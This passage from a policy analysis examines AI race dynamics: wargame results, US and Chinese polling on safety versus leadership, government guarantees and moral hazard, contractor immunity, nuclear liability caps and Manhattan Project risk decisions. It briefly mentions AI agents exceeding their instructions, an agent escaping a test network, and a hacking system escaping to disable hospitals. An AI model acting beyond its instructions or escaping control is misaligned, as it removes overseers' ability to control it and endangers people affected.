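State teams that fell behind often turned to force. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader, frequently by hacking, to stop it from finishing. Players resorted to nuclear weapons in a few games. Leaders in these games carried on until they were attacked, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states hold back.

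No team delayed deploying its most powerful system because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or build the technology together, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Many players had arrived worried about AI safety, so one might have expected them to be more careful than real officials.

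This evidence is only suggestive. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened when players tried something the rules didn't cover, and co-wrote the paper. They also learned from each other's sessions, so the 43 sessions are not independent tests, and they kept written records of only 17. One aim of the game is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which gives its designers a reason to value dramatic endings.

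The format also encourages recklessness. The rules set conditions for winning, players know roughly when the game will end, and a team that deploys a dangerous system on the last turn faces no consequences. Of the sessions held in person, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, so the Chinese government's moves mostly show what people in Western countries expect of it.

The facilitators came away more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Such a guarantee lowers the loss from coming second, which the risk threshold depends on.

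### American opinion on leading and on safety

Surveys cover far more people than games do, but their results depend heavily on whether a question mentions a trade-off. When it doesn't, most Americans want their country to lead. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 adults rated the importance of US leadership in AI from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest". About 72% rated it at least 6, and the same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at least 6. RAND concluded that the public gives "a resounding yes" on whether the United States must win the race.

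That conclusion goes further than the survey question supports, because respondents were not asked what they would give up to win, and a rating of 6 out of 10 suggests limited enthusiasm. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults, used verbal answer options instead of a numerical scale. In June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important.

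Other pollsters asked people to choose between caution and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey that asked people to choose between keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 1,001 registered voters chose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

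Two polls from 2026 measured support for stricter AI rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey in which the polling company Change Research told 2,702 voters that stricter rules might give China the lead. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a poll in which 1,007 likely voters compared mandatory safety standards with several alternatives.

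| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important is US leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% gave 6 or more |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Is it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries? | 79% said yes |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it that the US leads in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if slower, or go fast even with fewer rules? | 80% to 9% for rules |
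| Balara, December 2025 | Be careful, or go fast to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead? | A majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% to 8% for standards |

The polls' results lean the same way, but each poll has a weakness. Gallup's option favoring rules combined AI safety with data security, which almost everyone wants, and did not specify the rules. Fox's option favoring care was worded as managing risks "to the U.S.", so both options appealed to the national interest. Swartz's article gives no exact percentages for the choice about China.

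The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questions and recruited from online panels that people join by choice. Its option of no regulation also made users responsible for all illegal activity, which may have discouraged some people from choosing it. When the polling company YouGov repeated some of the institute's earlier questions in 2023, it got similar results, so the wording is a bigger concern than the panel. In one pair of questions, 57% of voters wanted to ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety requirements.

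Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in technology. The group would presumably have liked to find more than 9% support for speed, which may make the result more believable.

### Wanting both the lead and the rules

In the Gallup survey, 79% wanted an American lead and 80% would keep the rules even if that slowed development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% held both views. Swartz reports that in a March 2025 Change Research survey, most voters wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress, and most also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive.

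These views are compatible because rating something as important doesn't measure how much else a person would give up for it. The developer in the first section cares a good deal about leading, since it counts a rival's lead as 30 points worse than success, but it counts a catastrophe as 100 points worse. It would still want a safety rule that raised the chance of a rival's lead by 10 percentage points, as long as the rule cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 3 percentage points.

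Many respondents probably had milder dangers in mind than catastrophe, such as fraud or leaked data. They may also have doubted that rules would make the country lose its lead, since people asked to accept a premise in a survey don't necessarily believe it. And they may have understood "leadership" in different ways, for example as a reputation for building the safest systems.

Older respondents were both more concerned about AI and more likely to want the United States to lead in it. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over considered US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's, 73% of the older group were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. But in the Fox poll, voters under 30 were more likely than older voters to favour a slower pace, so concern about AI doesn't always lead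 people to choose caution over staying ahead of China.

The public is also unsure who is ahead. Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them about equal and 33% did not know. But in a poll by the British firm Public First, reported by Futurism, 51% of Americans said the United States was ahead and 24% said China was. Different answer options may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. If fear of falling behind makes people accept more risk, that fear is based on beliefs that can vary widely between polls.

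Gallup found that Americans' support for their military developing AI weapons depended on other countries developing them first. This resembles the copying in the race experiment and the best reply to an accelerating rival in the RAND game. The same voters could therefore support restraint or a build-up, depending on what they believe about China.

None of these polls asked how many months of the American lead people would give up for a given reduction in risk. Without such numbers, nobody can calculate a public risk threshold or a value for ψ.

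### Security professionals

One survey asked about risk tolerance more directly, and its respondents were much closer to government. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues asked more than 100 practitioners to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI in military operations, cybersecurity, intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The respondents included former under secretaries in the US government and retired generals or admirals. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, reports that a majority put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership.

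In this analysis's terms, the majority estimated p to be at least as high as their own risk threshold. A government that shared their estimates and values would have no reason to keep advancing at the present level of risk. Yet the argument that America must win relies on the concerns of people in this same profession.

But "at or above" includes people who think the risk is just acceptable, and about a hundred respondents cannot represent the whole profession. Former officials can also be franker than serving ones, who would have to defend a slowdown to a president. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. The institute also gave Han a grant to study safety in AI races, so two of the few direct studies of risk-taking in such races are linked to a funder with a strong position on the question.

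### Public opinion in China

Direct comparisons between the American and Chinese publics are rare. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of made-up proposals that varied at random in whether the rules aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers inferred preferences from many of these choices, so respondents didn't have to say outright that they preferred safety.

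Across the seven countries, a proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation. This preference was among the strongest in the United States, but in China it was weaker and could be due to chance. Chinese respondents also preferred national to international rules, while Americans had no clear preference and people in the other five countries favoured international rules. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries whose governments would have to agree on a slowdown, although Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general.

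Across the seven countries combined, people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared somewhat less about safety relative to innovation than others did. Officials and executives mostly come from this group. The American government emphasises innovation and leaves much to companies. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that this approach was the one least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans, so a public preference for safety evidently does not ensure a cautious government.

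Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, reported an earlier survey, from April 2024, of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. These students may one day run Chinese companies and ministries. About 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems and 35% supported one, whereas between 51% and 61% supported a pause in American polls from 2023. Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 80% expected it to do more good than harm. But 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

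The students' opposition to a pause probably has little to do with fear of losing a race, because the question described a pause for everyone. Optimism about AI is a simpler explanation. Nobody asked them whether China should lead or what risks it should take to do so. This is a large gap in the evidence, because the American argument for racing depends on how China would behave.

Corvino and Li point out other limits. Students at two elite universities do not represent the country. They gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, which may have made them wary of expressing unwelcome opinions in a state that monitors its citizens. Their support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches the government's stated position. Opinion may also have changed in the more than two years since then, as DeepSeek became famous and AI improved greatly.

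### Who should pay for harm

Pollsters often ask who should make the rules for AI, but much less often who should be liable when something goes wrong. In the Gallup survey, 54% of Americans wanted the government to write rules for AI companies, 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules, and 72% wanted independent experts to test systems for safety before release. The question closest to liability came from the AI Policy Institute, where only 8% chose the option of no regulation, which left users responsible for illegal activity. That option also had no safety standards, so the result does not show how many people would object to relieving developers of liability if strict standards remained in place.

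The published results don't address whether taxpayers should cover a developer's losses, or whether people would accept more risk if they knew the government would compensate victims. The answers could be very different for an accident that costs a few billion dollars than for a global catastrophe.

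## Who pays when a government-backed project fails

When an AI project fails, investors may lose their money, the developer may owe damages to people its system has harmed, and, in a catastrophe, everyone may suffer losses. A government that covers any of these losses can create moral hazard, in which a developer takes more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Governments can repay lenders and compensate many victims, but they cannot cover the losses from a global catastrophe.

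### The expectation of rescue

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre that costs 100, using 20 of its own money and borrowing 80. The project is equally likely to return 170 or 20. On average it returns 95, so it is a bad investment. Lenders who know the odds will demand a repayment of 140 if the project succeeds, because they will get only 20 if it fails. The owners can then expect to get back only 15 of the 20 they invest, so they drop the plan. If the government guarantees the loan, lenders ask for only 80 (leaving interest aside), the owners can expect to get back 45, and they build. On average the owners gain 25, the government loses 30, and the country is 5 worse off.

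This can happen even if the government promises nothing. An organisation has a soft budget constraint if it expects someone to rescue it when its money runs out. Kornai (2009) explains in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector* that the softness lies in this expectation, not in any single rescue, and that the expected probability of rescue can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the data-centre example, the owners come out ahead if lenders think the chance of a rescue is above 9%. Kornai thinks people expect rescue when they have seen many others rescued, when their organisation seems indispensable, or when they know those who control the money.

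Kornai's evidence comes from Hungary, where the state bailed out 38 hospitals in 1996 and 30 in 2002, including 16 it had already bailed out in 1996. He concludes that hospitals overspent because they counted on being saved. But the repeated bailouts do not show this, since a hospital with too little funding would also need saving twice.

### When German savings banks lost their guarantee

Germany's removal of public guarantees for its savings banks gave economists a better test. Until 2001, the guarantees protected the creditors of these banks, more than 400 mostly small lenders owned by local governments. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair, and the European Union ordered Germany to phase the guarantees out. Because they ended over a legal dispute rather than a banking crisis, later changes in lending are easier to attribute to their removal.

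*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) compares the banks' business loans before and after the decision. The savings banks dropped their riskiest borrowers and cut the average loan size by 17.2%. The average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health, rose by 7.5%. The remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest, although they were safer. The effect was larger at banks that had gained more from the guarantee, and absent at German banks that had never had one. New debts could still carry a guarantee until July 2005, so for most of the period the banks were reacting to a loss of protection they expected but had not fully felt. This fits Kornai's view that expectations drive behaviour.

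Guarantees can also make a bank more careful, because they lower its borrowing costs and so raise the future profits it would lose by failing. *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reports that this effect outweighed moral hazard at the same savings banks, which took more risk once their funding became more expensive. The two studies disagree about whether the guarantees increased or reduced risk-taking, so the German case supports the moral hazard argument but does not settle it.

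Both effects could occur in AI. A guarantee would let a developer borrow more and build faster, but a developer with a secure future would have more to lose from a scandal. A developer deep in debt might rush out a model to satisfy its lenders. The analogy with banks is limited because a bad bank loan mainly hurts the bank and its creditors, whereas an unsafe AI system can hurt people who have no dealings with the developer.

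### The backstop dispute

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". According to Storyboard18, she said a federal guarantee could lower borrowing costs and let the company take on more debt against its equity. The guarantee in the data-centre example has the same effects.

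Friar soon retracted the remark, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure. Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* that David Sacks, speaking for the White House, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and said of the leading companies, "If one fails, others will take its place". Sam Altman wrote on 6 November that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. The next day, officials said the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

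The refusal did not rule out other help. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI had already asked the government to extend manufacturing incentives to AI data centres, and a July 2025 order had directed the Commerce Department to offer large projects loans, grants and tax incentives. A guarantee encourages bad investments more than a tax credit does, because it pays only if the project fails, while a tax credit lowers the cost of building either way.

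Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and in a letter that November she accused the industry of a familiar strategy: "make enough risky bets, and then demand a taxpayer bailout" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). Soon after Friar's remark, Albergotti had argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (2025) that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

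Sacks's argument is convincing if one company fails through its own mistakes. It is weaker if the whole industry has borrowed too much, because there might be no healthy competitor to take over. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse. National-security framing makes such a promise even harder to believe, because an administration that calls losing to China a disaster would struggle to explain why it had let America's leading developers close.

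### Whether government shares would imply a rescue

If OpenAI gave the government the 5% stake it has suggested, officials would have a small financial reason to save the company. Shareholders are paid last when a company fails, so a rescue would have to cover what OpenAI owed its lenders before the government's shares were worth anything. After that, the government would gain only 5 cents for every dollar the rescue added to the total value of the shares, which makes protecting the stake a poor reason to spend public money.

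The political reasons for a rescue are stronger. Households that received dividends from AI companies would notice if the payments stopped, and officials who had praised the investment would be embarrassed. Altman's wider proposal, a 5% contribution from every leading company, would tie the government to the whole industry, and a promise not to intervene is least believable when a whole industry is at risk. By Kornai's reasoning, lenders would offer cheaper loans if they thought a rescue was even slightly more likely.

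A government can rescue a bankrupt developer without rewarding recklessness. If it took over the developer's data centres and kept them running but repaid nobody, shareholders and lenders would still bear the loss, so an owner who expected that kind of rescue would have little reason to gamble.

### Forgiven fund managers and indebted founders

Beijing worries that the managers of its state funds take too little risk. *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council*, a set of cabinet guidelines translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, is meant to correct "overly risk-averse fund managers", among other problems. Under the guidelines, officials should judge a fund by its overall results instead of by one failed project or one bad year. The Finance Ministry, quoted by Futu, plans to spare managers from liability if they did their work properly and followed the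 rules. In July 2026, President Xi added to the pressure to take risks by urging investors to "invest early, invest small", Chen reports.

Local practice is often harsher. KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* describes local governments that insist on "no loss of state assets" and hold fund managers responsible for losses for the rest of their lives. Managers protect themselves with buyback clauses, which require a company or its founder to buy back the fund's shares if the company misses a target, such as going public by a set date. These clauses have led to many lawsuits.

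A buyback clause turns an investment into something like a loan. If a founder accepted 10 million yuan and promised to return it with 8% interest compounded annually, they would owe 14.7 million yuan after five years. A founder personally liable for that sum would still owe it if the company failed, whereas an ordinary investor would absorb the loss of their own money. State funding with such a clause can therefore leave the developer, rather than the state, bearing the loss.

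At first, a founder with such a debt has a reason to avoid risk and prefer modest, reliable products. If the deadline approaches and the company still can't pay, the founder may have nothing left to lose and may release a product too early in the hope of reaching the target.

Rules that forgive managers for losses could reduce the use of buyback clauses, but only if managers trust auditors to honour those rules. KrASIA finds that state bodies apply them inconsistently. The reforms also still limit the risks that funds can take. Caixin's *China Overhauls State Investment Rules in Push for Tech, Efficiency* (2026) reports that new rules steer funds towards core technologies and away from speculation. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Negative List for Gov't-Backed Funds to Prevent Misguided Investments* describes a draft that would ban illegal guarantees and any investment that could expose a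 fund to unlimited liability.

Strong developers can refuse harsh terms. In DeepSeek's June 2026 funding round, its founder reportedly barred most investors from selling for five years, which is nearly the reverse of a buyback clause. Founders with fewer choices are more likely to have to personally guarantee the state's money.

### Immunity for building what the government ordered

In 1983 David Boyle, a US Marine, survived a helicopter crash at sea but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water, and a jury awarded $725,000. The case reached the highest court, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) established the government contractor defence by five votes to four. Victims cannot sue a supplier under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

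- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment matched them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that the government should decide how military equipment is designed, including how much safety to give up for combat effectiveness. It added that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government through higher prices. The duty to warn exists because suppliers would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers that might cost them the contract. In dissent, Justice William Brennan objected that approval might be no more than "a rubber stamp", and that a supplier could escape liability for an obvious defect by failing to notice it.

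Most AI that the US government buys would probably not qualify for the defence. The court explained that a supplier could not use it merely because an official had ordered a stock helicopter by model number, and a general-purpose language model is a similar off-the-shelf product. It is also hard to write precise specifications for a system whose behaviour emerges from training. The defence would be more likely to apply if an agency ordered a custom model without a particular safeguard and someone then sued over its absence.

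The duty to warn covers only known dangers, so it encourages developers to report what they find but gives them no reason to search for more. This is a serious gap for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it.

The Supreme Court narrowed contractors' immunity from lawsuits in April 2026, in a case about a suicide bombing by a worker for Fluor, a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan. The court held, by six votes to three, that a contractor cannot claim immunity for conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) explains. A developer whose agent exceeded its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, would have a weak claim to immunity under this ruling. Developers now have more reason to get written official approval for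 risky features.

### Indemnities for unusual hazards

An indemnity leaves victims free to sue but makes the government pay. Under Public Law 85-804, a US agency can promise to cover claims for death, injury and property damage that arise from a risk the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The standard clause, *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. Insurance pays first, and the contractor bears its own deductible and lost profits.

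Under the clause, a contractor whose directors cause the damage through wilful misconduct loses cover for its own property and for the government's claims against it, but keeps cover for claims by outside victims. This ensures that victims get paid, but it also removes one of the contractor's reasons to behave well. The contractor still cannot be certain of being covered, because the agency head must find each payment just and reasonable.

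An indemnity is the existing protection that could most easily cover AI. The clause does not restrict unusual hazards to particular technologies, so a contract could name an AI agent's escape from a test network as one. A separate defence rule, DFARS's *Indemnification under research and development contracts*, allows similar indemnities for research if the harm arises directly from performing the contract. If the developer also sold the model to the public, neither would cover harm done by public use. No frontier AI developer is publicly known to have received such an indemnity.

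### The nuclear cap

In 1957 Congress limited what nuclear companies would owe after an accident, because utilities and reactor suppliers were unwilling to build without a limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current system, in which each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of about $16.3 billion. In return, operators accept responsibility for all public damages up to the limit and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release.

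Public damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion. If a single American reactor caused that much damage, the bill would fall as follows:

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The plant's insurer | $0.5 billion |
| The owner of the failed reactor | about $0.17 billion |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | about $15.6 billion |
| Taxpayers, if Congress agrees, or else the victims | about $73.7 billion |

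The owner of the failed reactor would pay about 0.2% of the damages, apart from its insurance premiums. But it would also lose a reactor worth billions, which gives it a strong reason to avoid a meltdown. An AI developer might lose much less of its own property, since it could withdraw a harmful model and keep the data centre. The same liability cap would therefore weaken an AI developer's caution more than a reactor owner's.

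*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) nevertheless recommends a similar structure for AI, in which private insurance pays first, the industry second and the government last. The government could demand security and transparency in exchange. One difficulty is that AI has few leading developers. If six of them had to raise the $15.6 billion in the table, each would pay $2.6 billion. That might give them good reason to monitor each other's safety, but also to keep smaller companies out.

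The government also hires contractors to run nuclear sites, and the Energy Department can indemnify them for their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion. The government relies on penalties, including criminal penalties for staff who knowingly break safety rules, to keep the contractors careful. A government AI laboratory run by a private company could work the same way, but the government would need equally clear safety rules to enforce.

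### AI liability in Congress

No federal liability shield for AI developers appears to have become law by early December 2026. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, but only if the developers published technical documentation.

Bills that override state laws could protect developers indirectly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such draft in the House, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. How much either bill would shield developers depends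 on whether it also blocks ordinary negligence suits. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had left committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

Democrats have since pushed for more liability. In October Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on testing and company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). The bills will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

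The White House is considering a narrower form of relief. Its AI task force has urged agencies to go easier on companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an account by the software vendor Emergent. This would affect regulators' penalties, not victims' lawsuits. It might weaken deterrence slightly, but when companies hide accidents, no one else can learn from them.

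### A catastrophe has no insurer

Even without a shield, a company cannot pay more than it owns. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, a disaster that killed a million people would lead to claims of $10 trillion, about seven times the valuation OpenAI was seeking in September 2026. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay "judgment-proof." A shield therefore matters most for accidents that are expensive but survivable for the company, because bankruptcy already limits its loss from anything much larger.

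The US government could pay part of a $10 trillion bill by taxing or borrowing, though the sum is about a third of the country's annual output. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, and Trout points out that governments too would be judgment-proof in that case.

A guarantee therefore cannot directly raise the risk of extinction that a developer will accept. In the first section's example, the accepted risk rose from 30% to about 55% on the assumption that someone else could bear half of the loss. A guarantee could still bring the danger closer by paying for a bigger data centre.

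State backing can change a developer's estimate of risk. Suppose a developer will go ahead with a system only if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is below 30%. It estimates the chance at 40%, so it holds back. If official approval persuades it that the true figure is 25%, it will go ahead. This would be sensible if officials had tested the system more thoroughly, but not if they had relied on the developer's own tests. Staff might also feel that the government had become responsible for the outcome, although they would be in as much danger as before. Nobody has measured how common either reaction is.

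A government can make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe before it happens. Trout proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, which would rise with the estimated risk. Suppose the fee is 2 for each percentage point of risk. The example developer would then advance only if

(1 − p)G − pL − 200p > −R, which is to say when p < (G + R)/(G + L + 200).

With G = 10, R = 20 and L = 90, the threshold falls from 30% to 10%, the same as for a developer with no rival.

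The fee would depend on the risk, which is difficult to estimate. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, respondents would then do best by answering honestly, provided most others did too. Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee. The government based nuclear fees on a plant's maximum power output instead of an estimate of its risk, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely. A government would also have to be willing to charge the fee, which would be doubtful if it feared falling behind a rival.

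### Whose losses a government counts

A government might be more careful than a company, because a company's shareholders can lose only their investment in an accident, while a government must answer to the injured, their families and the taxpayers. If the example developer counted a catastrophe as a loss of 90 and its government counted it as 290, the developer would accept a risk of 30% and the government only 10%.

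That comparison leaves the gains unchanged, but a government also counts benefits that a company ignores, such as cheaper medicine or a stronger army. If the government multiplied the gain, the loss from a rival's lead and the loss from a catastrophe by the same factor, its threshold would stay at 30%. State control makes AI safer only if companies ignore a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. That is plausible for extinction, which would also destroy every future benefit, but less certain for ordinary accidents.

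American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence but not over its policy judgments, even when officials abuse their discretion. Victims of an AI system that the government designed itself could therefore find it harder to get compensation than victims of a company's product. People can punish a government at the next election, provided they learn what happened and have a vote.

People in other countries can't vote out the government that backs a project. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so an American government that counted only its own citizens would ignore about 96% of the deaths in a catastrophe that struck all countries equally. Ignoring foreign deaths may matter little for extinction, since losing every citizen should be deterrent enough. It matters more for an accident that mostly harms foreigners, such as the escape of a hacking system that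 disables hospitals in poorer countries with weak computer security.

Countries have partly solved this problem for nuclear power. Under a convention that took effect in 2015, members must set up national compensation systems and contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds what those systems cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) discusses nuclear agreements as a possible model for AI, but predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind should have. A radiation leak can usually be traced to one plant, whereas an AI accident might involve a developer in one country, a customer in another and victims in many others.

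## How earlier state weapons programmes weighed risk

Governments ran their own nuclear and biological weapons programmes, so officials decided how much danger to accept and often who would face it. Four questions apply to each case: what dangers people knew about, who decided how much risk to take, what part rivalry played, and who was harmed.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, worked with a group of physicists at Berkeley on the theory of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. In a 1991 interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer took the worry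 to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946. Burning can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is so transparent to it. Where the physics was uncertain, the three chose the assumption that made burning more likely to spread, for example that nitrogen nuclei fused about as readily as their size allowed.

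Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. In comments Horgan includes, the nuclear weapons historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the margin was smallest at tens of billions of degrees, where losses were still about 1.6 times gains. That is thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun, and no bomb the scientists were considering could heat enough air to that temperature. The report still called for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

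"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" was written in 1946, a year after the first atomic test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, so the decision to go ahead with the test relied on earlier calculations. Edward Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the scientists were then extrapolating further from known facts. But he was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubts.

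### Compton's limit

The best-known figure for this risk comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

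Neither figure appears in the 1946 report, which gives no probability of catastrophe and no basis for calculating one. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably stated the figure, because Compton never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with humanity's future.

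If Compton did hold this limit of three in a million, it was extremely strict by the standard of the risk threshold. The example developer's limit is 30%. To lower it to Compton's, the developer would have to count a catastrophe as a loss of about 10 million instead of 90.

Kent argues that even this limit was too loose. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent calculates that, to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, the risk of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year, even without counting the lives of future generations.

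Rivalry affected the project's speed more clearly than it affected how much risk its leaders would accept. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to continue because Germany might be building a bomb, but would try to quantify the danger as they worked. Buck quoted Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If that was Compton's view in 1942, he feared catastrophe far more than defeat. But this was easy to say in 1959, and nobody knows whether he would have stopped the project if the calculations had come out differently.

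Bethe said the scientists were certain before the Trinity test that the atmosphere would not ignite. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe played down their doubts. James Conant, a senior administrator who watched the test, saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group redo the ignition calculation, and they got essentially the same answer.

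A handful of people inside a secret project judged a risk to everyone on Earth. They were right, and well-understood physics allowed them to rule out the disaster almost completely. AI developers have no comparable calculation for the risk of losing control of an AI system, so estimates of that risk depend much more on judgement, and a developer's own judgement is more likely to reflect its hopes.

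### When the German rival disappeared

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, had good reason to fear a German one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had an organised uranium programme within a year. In 1940 it captured a Norwegian plant that was the world's largest producer of heavy water, a material useful for reactors. But as the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* explains, German researchers had become pessimistic about a bomb by mid-1941 and made little progress from 1942 onwards.

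When the Allies landed in France in 1944, they did not know how far Germany's atomic programme had got. An American intelligence unit called Alsos followed the armies across Europe, looking for German atomic research. In late November it found strong evidence at the University of Strasbourg that the programme had never got beyond research and development. The last fears of a German bomb ended in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium.

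The American project did not slow down after Germany surrendered. It tested its first bomb two months later, and the United States used two more against Japan in August. Japan was still fighting but was not a nuclear rival, because its own research had made little progress.

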